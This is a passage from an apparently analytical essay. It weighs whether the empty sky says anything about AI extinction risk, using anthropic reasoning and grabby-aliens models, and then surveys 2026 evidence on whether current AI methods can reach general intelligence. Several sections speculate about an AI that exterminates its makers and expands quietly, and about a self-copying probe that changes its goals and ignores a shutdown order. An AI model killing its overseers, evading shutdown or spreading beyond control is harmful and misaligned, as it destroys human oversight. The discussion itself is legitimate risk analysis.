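The last column is the same because *v* cancels out when the two chances are multiplied, leaving e^(−*A*), so a place that is both free and under an empty sky is equally rare at any speed. Another commenter on Lewis's essay argued without algebra that colonisation would have prevented our observations just as surely as a visible wave of colonists would.

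A defender of the speed reply can answer that no observers remain in the places already taken, so only the places still free should count, and observers in most of those see nothing. The speed reply works only if this restriction is legitimate, which depends on the disputed question of how to reason from one's own existence.

### Would a rational AI stay at home?

In the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov offered a different reason why we see no alien civilisations. As Ivliev summarises the article, Popov expects advanced civilisations to become too complex for their members to control, so they hand more and more of their big decisions to AI. If the wish to fill a galaxy comes mainly from prestige or romance, a rational AI will advise against it. By the same reasoning, an AI that had killed its makers might not expand either, if it saw no point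 in an empire.

Ivliev replied a month later that rationality depends on goals. An AI that saw no reason to build a galactic empire might still see good reason to make backups. He argues that backups are worth making if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is the value the civilisation puts on surviving, and *c* is the share of its available energy needed to send backups to other stars. If *c* is tiny, almost any *p* and *V* satisfy this condition.

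His estimates do make *c* look tiny. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers in nine hours to one square kilometre of space near the Earth. At 10% of the speed of light it carries a hundred times as much, which a civilisation using 10¹⁶ watts would consume in less than half a second. There are roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, and a probe at the slower speed would take 10,000 years to reach the farthest. A programme that launched one probe a year could send one to each system in that time. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

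These figures cover only the energy of motion. A probe must also brake if it is to stop and build something, and a rocket that carries its own braking fuel needs a far greater mass at launch. No one knows whether 10 kilograms of equipment could start an industry on an asteroid. I still expect the energy and materials needed to be small compared with the resources of a civilisation that runs an economy in space, so the argument still holds.

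The inequality omits a risk that might matter more to an AI. It could not supervise a copy of itself a hundred light-years away. The copy may change its goals and return as a rival. An AI that had killed its makers to remove a threat might not want to create another. Ivliev expects probes to copy themselves only within set limits, with audits and a way to shut them down. But a shutdown order would take a century to travel that far, and it would work only if the copy obeyed.

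Popov's explanation also has to hold for practically every AI, whereas Ivliev's needs only one that decides to leave. Kipping notes that explanations that assume universal choices have been said to commit the "monocultural fallacy". Popov's avoids this fallacy only if rationality forces all AIs to the same conclusion, which it can't do if they start with different goals.

Ivliev argues for expansion, but of a kind that would be much harder to see. His probes are small, mostly dormant and use little energy, so a galaxy could hold a great many of them without giving off extra infrared light. He nevertheless infers that no old civilisation within reach of us got as far as launching them, because we have found no artefacts. That inference is weak, as he partly concedes. Hardly anyone has searched the Moon, the asteroids or stable orbits for artefacts, and a small dead machine would be very hard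 to find.

So observation doesn't exclude an AI that killed its makers and then spread quietly. Ivliev's civilisations, however, are quiet because they want to avoid waste and protect living worlds. An AI with an open-ended goal that had just exterminated its makers is unlikely to show that restraint, although it might keep quiet to hide from other AIs.

### The arithmetic of silent death

Silent death is possible, then, in several forms. To explain the empty sky it must also happen almost every time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each civilisation at our stage has a 27% chance of a silent AI death, that the fates of different civilisations are independent, and that all the others become visible. The chance that ten civilisations in a row die silently is

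0.27¹⁰ ≈ 0.000002

or two in a million. With 100 million civilisations the chance is zero for any practical purpose.

This sum treats 27% as a known risk, like the chance of drawing a marked card from a freshly shuffled pack. Much of our uncertainty about AI isn't like that, because the failures might share a cause, such as the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence. Suppose we give a 1% credence to the idea that some common cause makes silent death certain, and otherwise keep the 27% and the independence. The chance that all ten die silently becomes

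0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000002 ≈ 0.01

The total stays near 1% however many civilisations there are, because the common cause affects them all at once. Multiplying small probabilities together therefore refutes only the version of the AI filter in which each civilisation's risk is independent of the others'.

This argument depends heavily on the common cause being certain to kill. A 99% death rate seems high enough for ten civilisations, since all ten would die silently about 90% of the time. In a galaxy as crowded as Garrett's, though, a million would escape, and it is hard to think of a fact about AI development reliable enough to stop them all.

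A physical limit could reliably prevent expansion. Perhaps no machine can survive the trip between stars and rebuild itself on arrival. This explanation also avoids the monocultural fallacy, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choices. But such a limit would keep every civilisation at home, including those whose AI served them well, so it would explain the lack of expansion without any deaths. For AI to be the filter, a common cause must make it kill its makers and then keep it from expanding.

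How seriously to take the surviving 1% depends on whether other civilisations ever existed. If we knew that ten had reached our stage and all had gone silent, and if silent AI death were the only way to go silent, our credence in the common cause would rise from 1% to 99.98%. If we instead thought it equally likely that there were ten or none, the common cause would start at 0.5%, because it requires the ten to exist, and the empty sky would raise it only to about 1%. Almost all the remaining probability would go to the hypothesis that there were no other civilisations.

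## Does an empty sky say anything about our own chances?

If many civilisations had reached our stage and a good share of them had gone on to spread visibly, the sky would not be empty. So either few reached our stage, or few of those that did went on to spread visibly. The second possibility implies a late filter, which is why an empty sky could be evidence against our own survival. The strength of that evidence depends on how much we know about the early steps and on what we can infer from the fact that we exist.

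An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that either nearly all civilisations at our stage go on to expand, or only one in a thousand does, and that each hypothesis has a 50% chance. Suppose also that we have almost no idea how common such civilisations are, so the average number in a region the size of the observable universe is equally likely to be any power of ten from 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰. Finally, suppose that the whole universe is big enough for people like us to exist somewhere in every case.

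An empty sky roughly excludes every average that would produce more than one expansion. That leaves averages from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 on the hopeful hypothesis, a span of 20 factors of ten, and from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000 on the bleak one, a span of 23. The probability of the bleak hypothesis therefore rises only slightly, from 50% to 23/43, or about 53%. A different rule for reasoning from our own existence gives 99.9% from the same facts.

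### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all possible observers, so your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you had been picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, the group you count yourself as part of.

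In a thought experiment, an experimenter flips a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails or two if it lands heads, each in an identical room. If you wake up in one of these rooms, SIA makes heads twice as likely as tails, because heads produces twice as many people in your position. SSA leaves the chance of heads at one half, because everyone in the experiment sees the same room whichever way the coin lands.

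In the opening example, the hopeful hypothesis allows about one civilisation at our stage, and the bleak one allows about a thousand. SIA weights the hypotheses in proportion to these numbers, so the odds become a thousand to one in favour of the bleak hypothesis.

Olson and Ord derived the general rule. Let *q* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand across the cosmos, and let *P*(*q*) be the probability we gave to each value of *q* beforehand. If we are ignorant enough about how often civilisations arise, SIA changes this to

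*P*(*q*) → *P*(*q*)/*q*

with a rescaling so that the total stays at 1. The lower *q* is, the more civilisations like ours can arise before expanding ones fill all the space. In their model a sky survey that finds nothing makes no further difference to *q*. The pessimism comes from our existing in a place nobody has taken over, and better telescopes would not relieve it. Only a successful expansion by humanity would, which is a little late to be useful.

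### Grace's doomsday argument

Katja Grace had reached a similar conclusion in 2010 with a much simpler example, which she called SIA doomsday. There are three planets and three stages of life, and we are at the middle stage. There are also three possible worlds, which start out equally likely, and the filter is in a different place in each. In every world, exactly one planet gets all the way through.

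| Position of the filter | Planets that reach stages 1, 2 and 3 | At the start | After "I exist" | After "I am at stage 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 33% | 47% | 60% |

The first update multiplies each world's probability by its population. If every planet has the same number of observers at each stage it reaches, the populations are in the ratio 3:5:7. The second update multiplies by the share of each world's observers who are at stage 2, as we are. That share is a third in the first world, a fifth in the second and three sevenths in the third, so the ratio becomes 1:1:3. The probability of a late filter has risen from 33% to 60%. With a million planets instead of three, and still only one getting through, it would reach 99.9998%.

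Under SSA, the result depends on the reference class. If the class includes everyone at every stage, only the second update applies, and the probability of a late filter ends at about 45%. If it includes only people at stage 2, everyone in the class is at stage 2 in all three worlds, so the probabilities stay at 33% each.

Rejecting SIA is not enough to escape the argument. If a civilisation that reaches stage 3 fills a galaxy and has vastly more members than all the others together, the three worlds have nearly equal populations. Each world's share of people at stage 2 is then proportional to the number of people at that stage, so SSA with the widest reference class also gives 1:1:3. Avoiding Grace's conclusion requires a narrow reference class and a reason for choosing it, and nobody has found a reason that most researchers accept.

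### What is wrong with the argument?

SIA has strange consequences in other cases. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, physicists have two theories that fit every observation equally well, but one implies a trillion times more observers. Before anyone runs the experiment that would decide between them, a philosopher who uses SIA can conclude that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd. Defenders of SIA can accept the conclusion, but they then need to explain why it seems so wrong.

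Olson and Ord apply the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the speed of spacecraft. Suppose one expert convinces you that spacecraft can never go much faster than 10% of the speed of light, and another that they can reach 90%, so you give each view a 50% chance. Slower expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours, in inverse proportion to the cube of the speed. Under SIA, the odds therefore favour the slow view by 9³, or 729, to one, and you should be 99.9% sure of it. They propose this as a test. If fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, something is wrong with their model or with SIA, and the pessimism about survival loses its support too. A perfect survey that found no expanding civilisations would remove the prediction about speed but not the one about survival.

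The physicist Ken Olum argued in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2003) that a civilisation spanning a galaxy would have so many members that a typical observer should belong to one, but we don't. Either almost no civilisation ever grows that large, for unknown reasons, or we are making a mistake in how we reason from our existence. A late filter could well be what keeps civilisations small, so the puzzle partly supports Grace's argument as well as posing a problem for it.

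Simulations can cancel the argument. Suppose each expanding civilisation runs the same large number of simulations of people at our stage. Almost all observers like us are then simulated, and their number depends on how many civilisations expand. The bleak hypothesis in the opening example has a thousand times more civilisations, but only a thousandth of them expand, so both hypotheses produce the same number of observers like us and the probability returns to 50%.

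Such simulations would need very little of their makers' resources. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook uses Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our supercluster of galaxies could simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. A civilisation that used 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources for one second could simulate several times as many lives as humans have lived so far. But nobody knows whether simulated people would have experiences, or whether anyone would bother to make them. If we are in a simulation, we also face the danger that somebody switches it off.

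Even if the argument for a late filter works, the filter is probably not an expanding AI, because an AI that spread beyond Earth would have passed the filter. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Cook's report distinguished between a simulation ending, a misaligned AI converting Earth, and intelligence never leaving Earth. Grace's argument makes only the last of these more likely, since an AI that converted Earth would probably convert other places too.

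### The case that the filter is behind us

An early filter would make the sky empty without threatening anyone alive today. It is usually described as a series of hard steps, each a piece of evolutionary trial and error whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. In Hanson's example, five locks must be picked within an hour. In the rare runs that succeed, the easy locks take roughly their normal times, and the rest of the hour is split evenly between the hard locks and the time left over at the end, which averages about 0.24 hours.

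With *n* hard steps and a time limit *T*, the chance of success is proportional to *T*ⁿ. The two hardest locks, with expected times of 10 and 100 hours, have about a one in 2,000 chance of both opening within an hour. Within two hours the chance is about four times as large, since 2² = 4. With six hard steps, doubling the time would multiply the chance by 64. Biologists use the same model for cancer, where one cell must accumulate several unlikely mutations during a lifetime.

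*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses the even spacing to estimate the number of hard steps. Earth will have had about 5.4 billion years between first becoming habitable and losing the ability to support complex life, and about 1.1 billion of those years remain. If *e* hard steps have occurred, the remaining time should average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years, which gives *e* ≈ 4. Applying the same formula to the roughly 0.4 billion years that life seems to have taken to appear gives *e* ≈ 12. The paper uses six in its calculations as a cautious middle value. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on two noisy durations from one planet, and the method assumes that hard steps occurred.

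The spacing also doesn't identify the hardest step. Wilman and colleagues report that researchers most often suggest the origin of complex cells. All plants, animals and fungi share one complex-celled ancestor, and the oldest fossils of complex cells are about 1.78 billion years old, some two billion years younger than the first life. Simple life appeared fairly soon after Earth had liquid water. But this early start is weak evidence that life begins easily, because if later steps need a lot of time, observers will evolve only on planets where life started early.

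### Why an empty galaxy need not surprise us

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that our ignorance of the early steps removes most of the puzzle. People usually put one best guess for each factor into the Drake equation and multiply, which treats every guess as certain.

Their illustration has nine factors, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion, so we would expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we draw each factor at random from its range, the average is still 100, but a minority of draws with very high products accounts for much of it. Half of the draws give fewer than nine civilisations, and 21% give an empty galaxy.

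The real factors are far less certain than this. Sandberg and colleagues judged that estimates for the origin of life could reasonably span 200 factors of ten. When they used ranges for all the factors, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They then examined how various observations would change the probability that we are alone.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
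|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations at 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy among 100,000 with most of its starlight in use | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

How much the silence tells us about our own prospects depends on which estimates it changes. The last kind of evidence cut their median estimate for the fraction of planets where life begins by a factor of about 10³⁷. None of the evidence cut their median estimate for how long civilisations last by much more than a factor of two. The first estimate fell far more because we know least about how often life begins. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

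"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" acknowledges that its conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps fell below about seven orders of magnitude, which finding an independent origin of life on Mars might help to bring about. Its span of 200 orders of magnitude is also a judgement. But the paper reached a similar result by drawing each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates. That gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we have detected no one else.

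A more serious difficulty is that these calculations give no extra weight to hypotheses that imply more observers, as the self-indication assumption (SIA) requires. Cook started from a similar range of assumptions and found that, under SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1%. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of observers in civilisations that have not yet expanded, it was 85%. Sandberg and colleagues have therefore dissolved the paradox only for people who reject SIA.

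### Grabby aliens

Hard steps make it puzzling that we appeared so early. If the chance of success rises as *T*ⁿ, planets that stay habitable for a very long time should produce most civilisations, and some small stars will last about two thousand times longer than the Sun. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless those stars' planets are unsuitable and the number of hard steps is low.

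Their answer is that "grabby" civilisations impose a deadline. A grabby civilisation expands steadily, lasts, visibly changes the space it controls and prevents others from arising there. If such civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who arises independently must do so before then. The model has three parameters:

- **The power *n*** determines how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. They estimate it from the hard steps in Earth's history, with a middle value of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12.
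- **The rate of appearance** determines when the universe fills up. They estimate it by treating today's date as typical of the dates when grabby civilisations begin, on the assumption that our descendants might found one.
- **The speed of expansion** is the same for all of them. They estimate it from the fact that we don't see any.

An empty sky is unsurprising if civilisations expand fast, because each one arrives so soon after its own light that few observers see it coming. A slow civilisation would be visible for a long time before it arrived, and would usually look much larger than the full Moon. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light therefore fit our observations badly, and Hanson and colleagues favour more than half the speed of light. They estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion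 years.

The inference about speed relies on SSA, because it uses the share of still-free places that have an empty sky. SIA instead uses the number of places that are both free and under an empty sky, which is the same at any expansion speed in Olson and Ord's formulas. Under SIA, the empty sky is therefore no evidence that aliens expand fast.

The model also implies that the more civilisations we think our galaxy has had, the lower we should rate our own chance of becoming grabby. With *n* = 6 and expansion near the speed of light, we should expect another civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 ever become grabby. For Garrett's 100 million civilisations, the chance of becoming grabby would have to be roughly one in a trillion. This doesn't show that our chances are poor, since someone who thinks they are good can conclude that no other civilisation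 has existed in our galaxy.

Critics have disputed nearly every part of this argument. Cook could not reproduce the central result. Using the reference class that Hanson and colleagues implicitly assume, he was about 85% confident that there are no grabby civilisations in the part of the universe we could ever reach. That confidence depends heavily on whether planets around small stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, his calculation also favours the existence of grabby civilisations. Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* and called the analysis careful. One point in dispute is whether the time Earth has left is legitimate evidence about the number of hard steps.

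*Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, a LessWrong essay, objects that humanity is not a natural sample for this kind of statistics, and offers another explanation for our earliness. Most civilisations may accidentally create an AI that soon ends all sentient life, so that most members of civilisations live in young ones. That would explain why our civilisation is young, but not why it arose so early in the history of the universe. A commenter discussing Hanson's *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* says Kipping thinks civilisations hardly ever become grabby. Ivliev supposes that they do expand, but not visibly. Hanson and colleagues allow for that possibility, and admit that the empty sky would then be no evidence of how fast civilisations expand.

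### How much should this change the estimate for AI?

Reasoning about the filter raises the probability of silent fates and lowers that of fates that end in expansion. A lethal AI could belong to either group, so we have to treat the two cases separately. Suppose that before considering the sky we assign an 80% chance to surviving and expanding, 10% to a lethal AI that expands, 1% to a lethal AI that stays silent and 9% to all other silent fates, including comfortable ones. Suppose also that whichever fate awaits us is the usual one, that one civilisation in a thousand escapes a silent fate and expands, and that we know as little about the number of civilisations as in the opening example.

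| Fate | Before | After, without SIA | After, with SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and expansion | 80% | 78.8% | 0.8% |
| Lethal AI that expands | 10% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Lethal AI that stays silent | 1% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Any other silent fate | 9% | 10.2% | 89.2% |
| **Extinction by AI, in total** | **11%** | **11.0%** | **10.0%** |

SIA greatly reduces our chance of expanding into space, but it also slightly lowers the total risk from AI, because the kinds of lethal AI it makes less likely were more probable to begin with than the kinds it makes more likely. The total depends heavily on how much of the 10% we gave to silent fates is due to AI. If half of it were, AI risk would start at 15% and rise to about 50% with SIA, but only to 15.5% without it. Adding simulations, on the assumptions used earlier, would return every figure to its starting value.

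So an empty sky should greatly raise the estimate of extinction by AI only for someone who accepts SIA, thinks there are few or no simulations of people like us, and believes AI is a leading cause of silent endings. The last belief is hard to defend, because so much would have to happen for an AI to kill its makers and then not spread into space. Someone who doubts any of the three has little reason to raise their estimate by more than about one percentage point, and someone who accepts only SIA may have to lower it.

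## Do current AI methods lack something that general intelligence needs?

We can learn little about the danger from astronomy, so an estimate has to come mostly from evidence about AI itself. One reason to doubt extinction within decades is that AGI may not be near. Some researchers go further and argue that current methods can't produce AGI at all, because they lack an ability that general intelligence needs. These researchers disagree about which ability is missing, and the results of 2026 have weakened some of their arguments far more than others.

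### How developers build today's models

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. For each prediction, the model receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and becomes very large as *p* approaches 0. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, which makes the model good at continuing almost any text.

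The next stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program changes the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. People can judge the attempts, but a computer is faster and cheaper, so developers favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Models trained this way learn to reason at length, try several approaches and correct mistakes before they answer.

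Developers put the trained model in a harness, a program that lets it run code, search the web, keep files and work for hours. The model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns later has to fit into the text it is processing or into files it can reread.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It is hard to tell whether later progress counts against this view, because the models of 2026 owe a great deal to reinforcement learning and better harnesses as well as to scale, and a respondent could credit those for the improvement. Sceptics who named a particular missing ability made claims that are easier to test.

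### Generalising beyond the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on cases that don't. A child who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper. Early language models multiplied short numbers well but long ones badly, as if they had learned many examples but not the rule. Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those of algebra.

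In June 2025 an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, seemed to prove Marcus right. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size the reasoning models also began to reason less, and giving them the solution method barely helped. In his column *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus took the paper as a devastating blow to the idea that such models reason reliably.

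Critics replied that the test partly measured how long a model could write without making an error. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen, and the models had to write out every move. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time, and would almost never complete 32,767. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, also correctly noted that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. But as Marcus pointed out in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, an AI had generated that reply, it was full of errors, and its human author had meant it as a joke. The length of the solutions doesn't explain the drop in effort as easily, though a model that stops because a solution is too long to write out correctly doesn't necessarily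 lack the rule.

The dispute matters less now, because a model that has been given tools to run code can write and run a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus could fairly answer that a program is the kind of symbolic tool he has been recommending.

Marcus made a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on unfamiliar games, the model wrote down the rules as logical statements and invented a compact shorthand to keep track of the game. Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model a genuine advance and its use of symbolic world models "extraordinarily vindicating". But if symbols were the missing ingredient, Astra now has them, so it may support Marcus's theory of what intelligence needs while undermining his doubts about whether the industry would get there. How far depends on whether engineers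 built the symbols in or the model learned to use them, and OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

Marcus did not accept the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra was AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had placed a bet on ten tasks, and as far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

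### Learning a new skill from a few examples

Intelligence, in the AI researcher François Chollet's view, is how efficiently someone picks up a skill they have never practised. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it at almost any task with enough training. In 2019 he published a test of intelligence in this sense, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

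| Test | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 75.7% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest | 91.25% for the winner of the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | below 1% for every leading model at launch | 81.2% in the standard harness and 100% in a more generous one, by December 2026 |

Chollet changed his mind early. After the jump in OpenAI's o3's score on the first test, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Scores on the second test stayed low for longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that none of the 1,455 competing teams had scored above 24%. A year later four teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). These systems run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets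 for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard in twelve hours, using four graphics processors and a compressed open model.

Models took the least time to beat the third test, ARC-AGI-3. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Some people blamed the low scores on the bare harness. The Decoder reported that Chollet rejected this explanation, arguing that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so a general intelligence shouldn't need special help either. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which preserves the model's earlier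 reasoning and condenses long conversations.

Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far in attributing the second figure to the harness. The second harness contains no hints about the games, but it lets the model remember its own thoughts between moves, which every human player does without trying. Even in the standard harness, the best score had risen from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by blind trial and error.

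Scores still depend on the harness. In December, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the generous harness and 70.3% in the standard one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Faisal also reports that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3, part of the contest for offline systems, remains unclaimed.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Any system that meets this definition must be able to solve ARC-AGI-3, but solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system meets it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has long warned against this kind of inference. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she criticised the habit of treating success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence.

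Mitchell and her colleagues later tested for the problem in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They gave models grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, each built around a simple concept, and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the grids were presented as text, the best models matched people's accuracy. But the models' rules often relied on superficial shortcuts and captured the intended concept far less often than people's rules did. Judging models by their answers alone can therefore overestimate how much they understand. It can also underestimate it, because when the grids were presented as images, some models found the right rule but failed to apply it.

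One result from the 2026 contest supports Mitchell's warning. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score on the private set. Nobody would call a model that small a general intelligence, so narrow methods must be able to solve a fair amount of ARC-AGI-2. Her warning fits Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 less well, because a superficial shortcut seems unlikely to let a model learn dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need.

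The foundation now plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test what it calls the "invention gap", tasks that need a new idea and not just the use of a known one. The foundation has always said that it would keep writing tests until it could find nothing that people learn easily and machines don't, though critics may see the new test as moving the goalposts. Still, learning the rules of a small unfamiliar world from scratch is no longer the hard part for AI, as it was once supposed to be.

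### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks text is a poor source for learning how the world works. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model at the time. He wants AI to use mostly video and other sensory data to learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds such systems.

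The comparison of bytes is weaker than it looks, because most of what we see is repetitive and people born blind become as intelligent as anyone else. The success on ARC-AGI-3 is also evidence that a language model can form a model of an unfamiliar environment and plan with it. But those environments are tidy grids in which nothing happens until the player moves. A kitchen is full of slippery, breakable and half-hidden things, and a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. LeCun often points out that no robot matches a house cat, and the puzzle and mathematics results don't bear on that.

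LeCun has another argument, about errors. If a model has a chance *e* of going wrong at each token, and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of getting through *n* tokens is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

which shrinks rapidly as the answer gets longer. This is the same arithmetic as in the Tower of Hanoi. In November 2026 a mathematician and a language model produced a proof of 17.4 million lines. If each line had carried even a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal and uncorrected error, the chance of a sound proof would have been about one in 36 million.

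LeCun's formula is right if mistakes are permanent, but that assumption is wrong. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right only half the time, but a checker rejects every bad attempt and the model tries again. A task of 1,000 steps then takes about 2,000 attempts on average. Without the checker, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right would be about one in 10³⁰¹. Models trained to reread and test their own work do some of this checking themselves, and in mathematics a computer can do it perfectly. But a checker doesn't show which valid steps lead toward the goal, so a search can go on forever without reaching it. The long proofs of 2026 therefore also needed the model, the human, or both to judge well which steps to try.

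### New explanations and the mathematics of 2026

The most philosophical objection comes from followers of the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argued that people are universal explainers, meaning they can create explanations that past observations don't contain. Darwin, for example, did not arrive at natural selection by extrapolating from measurements of beaks. On this view, creativity is all or nothing, and a language model lacks it because it can only recombine what people have already written. Deutsch's followers conclude that more computing power will never turn a language model into an AGI, and that we would first need a philosophical breakthrough about how people create knowledge.

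Mathematics is a good place to test this, because everyone can agree on whether a problem was open. In mid-2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, a model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Even then, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", a judgement that was out of date within months for proving hard theorems.

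On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these fully solved the problem and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which can be found mostly by search. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%.

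Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with the company's models. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the difference up to any number *n* never gets much larger than √*n*, which is 1,000 for a million. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets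 a computer check every step (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must keep some smaller subspace within itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. An internal Claude model constructed a transformation that doesn't, in a five-page paper.

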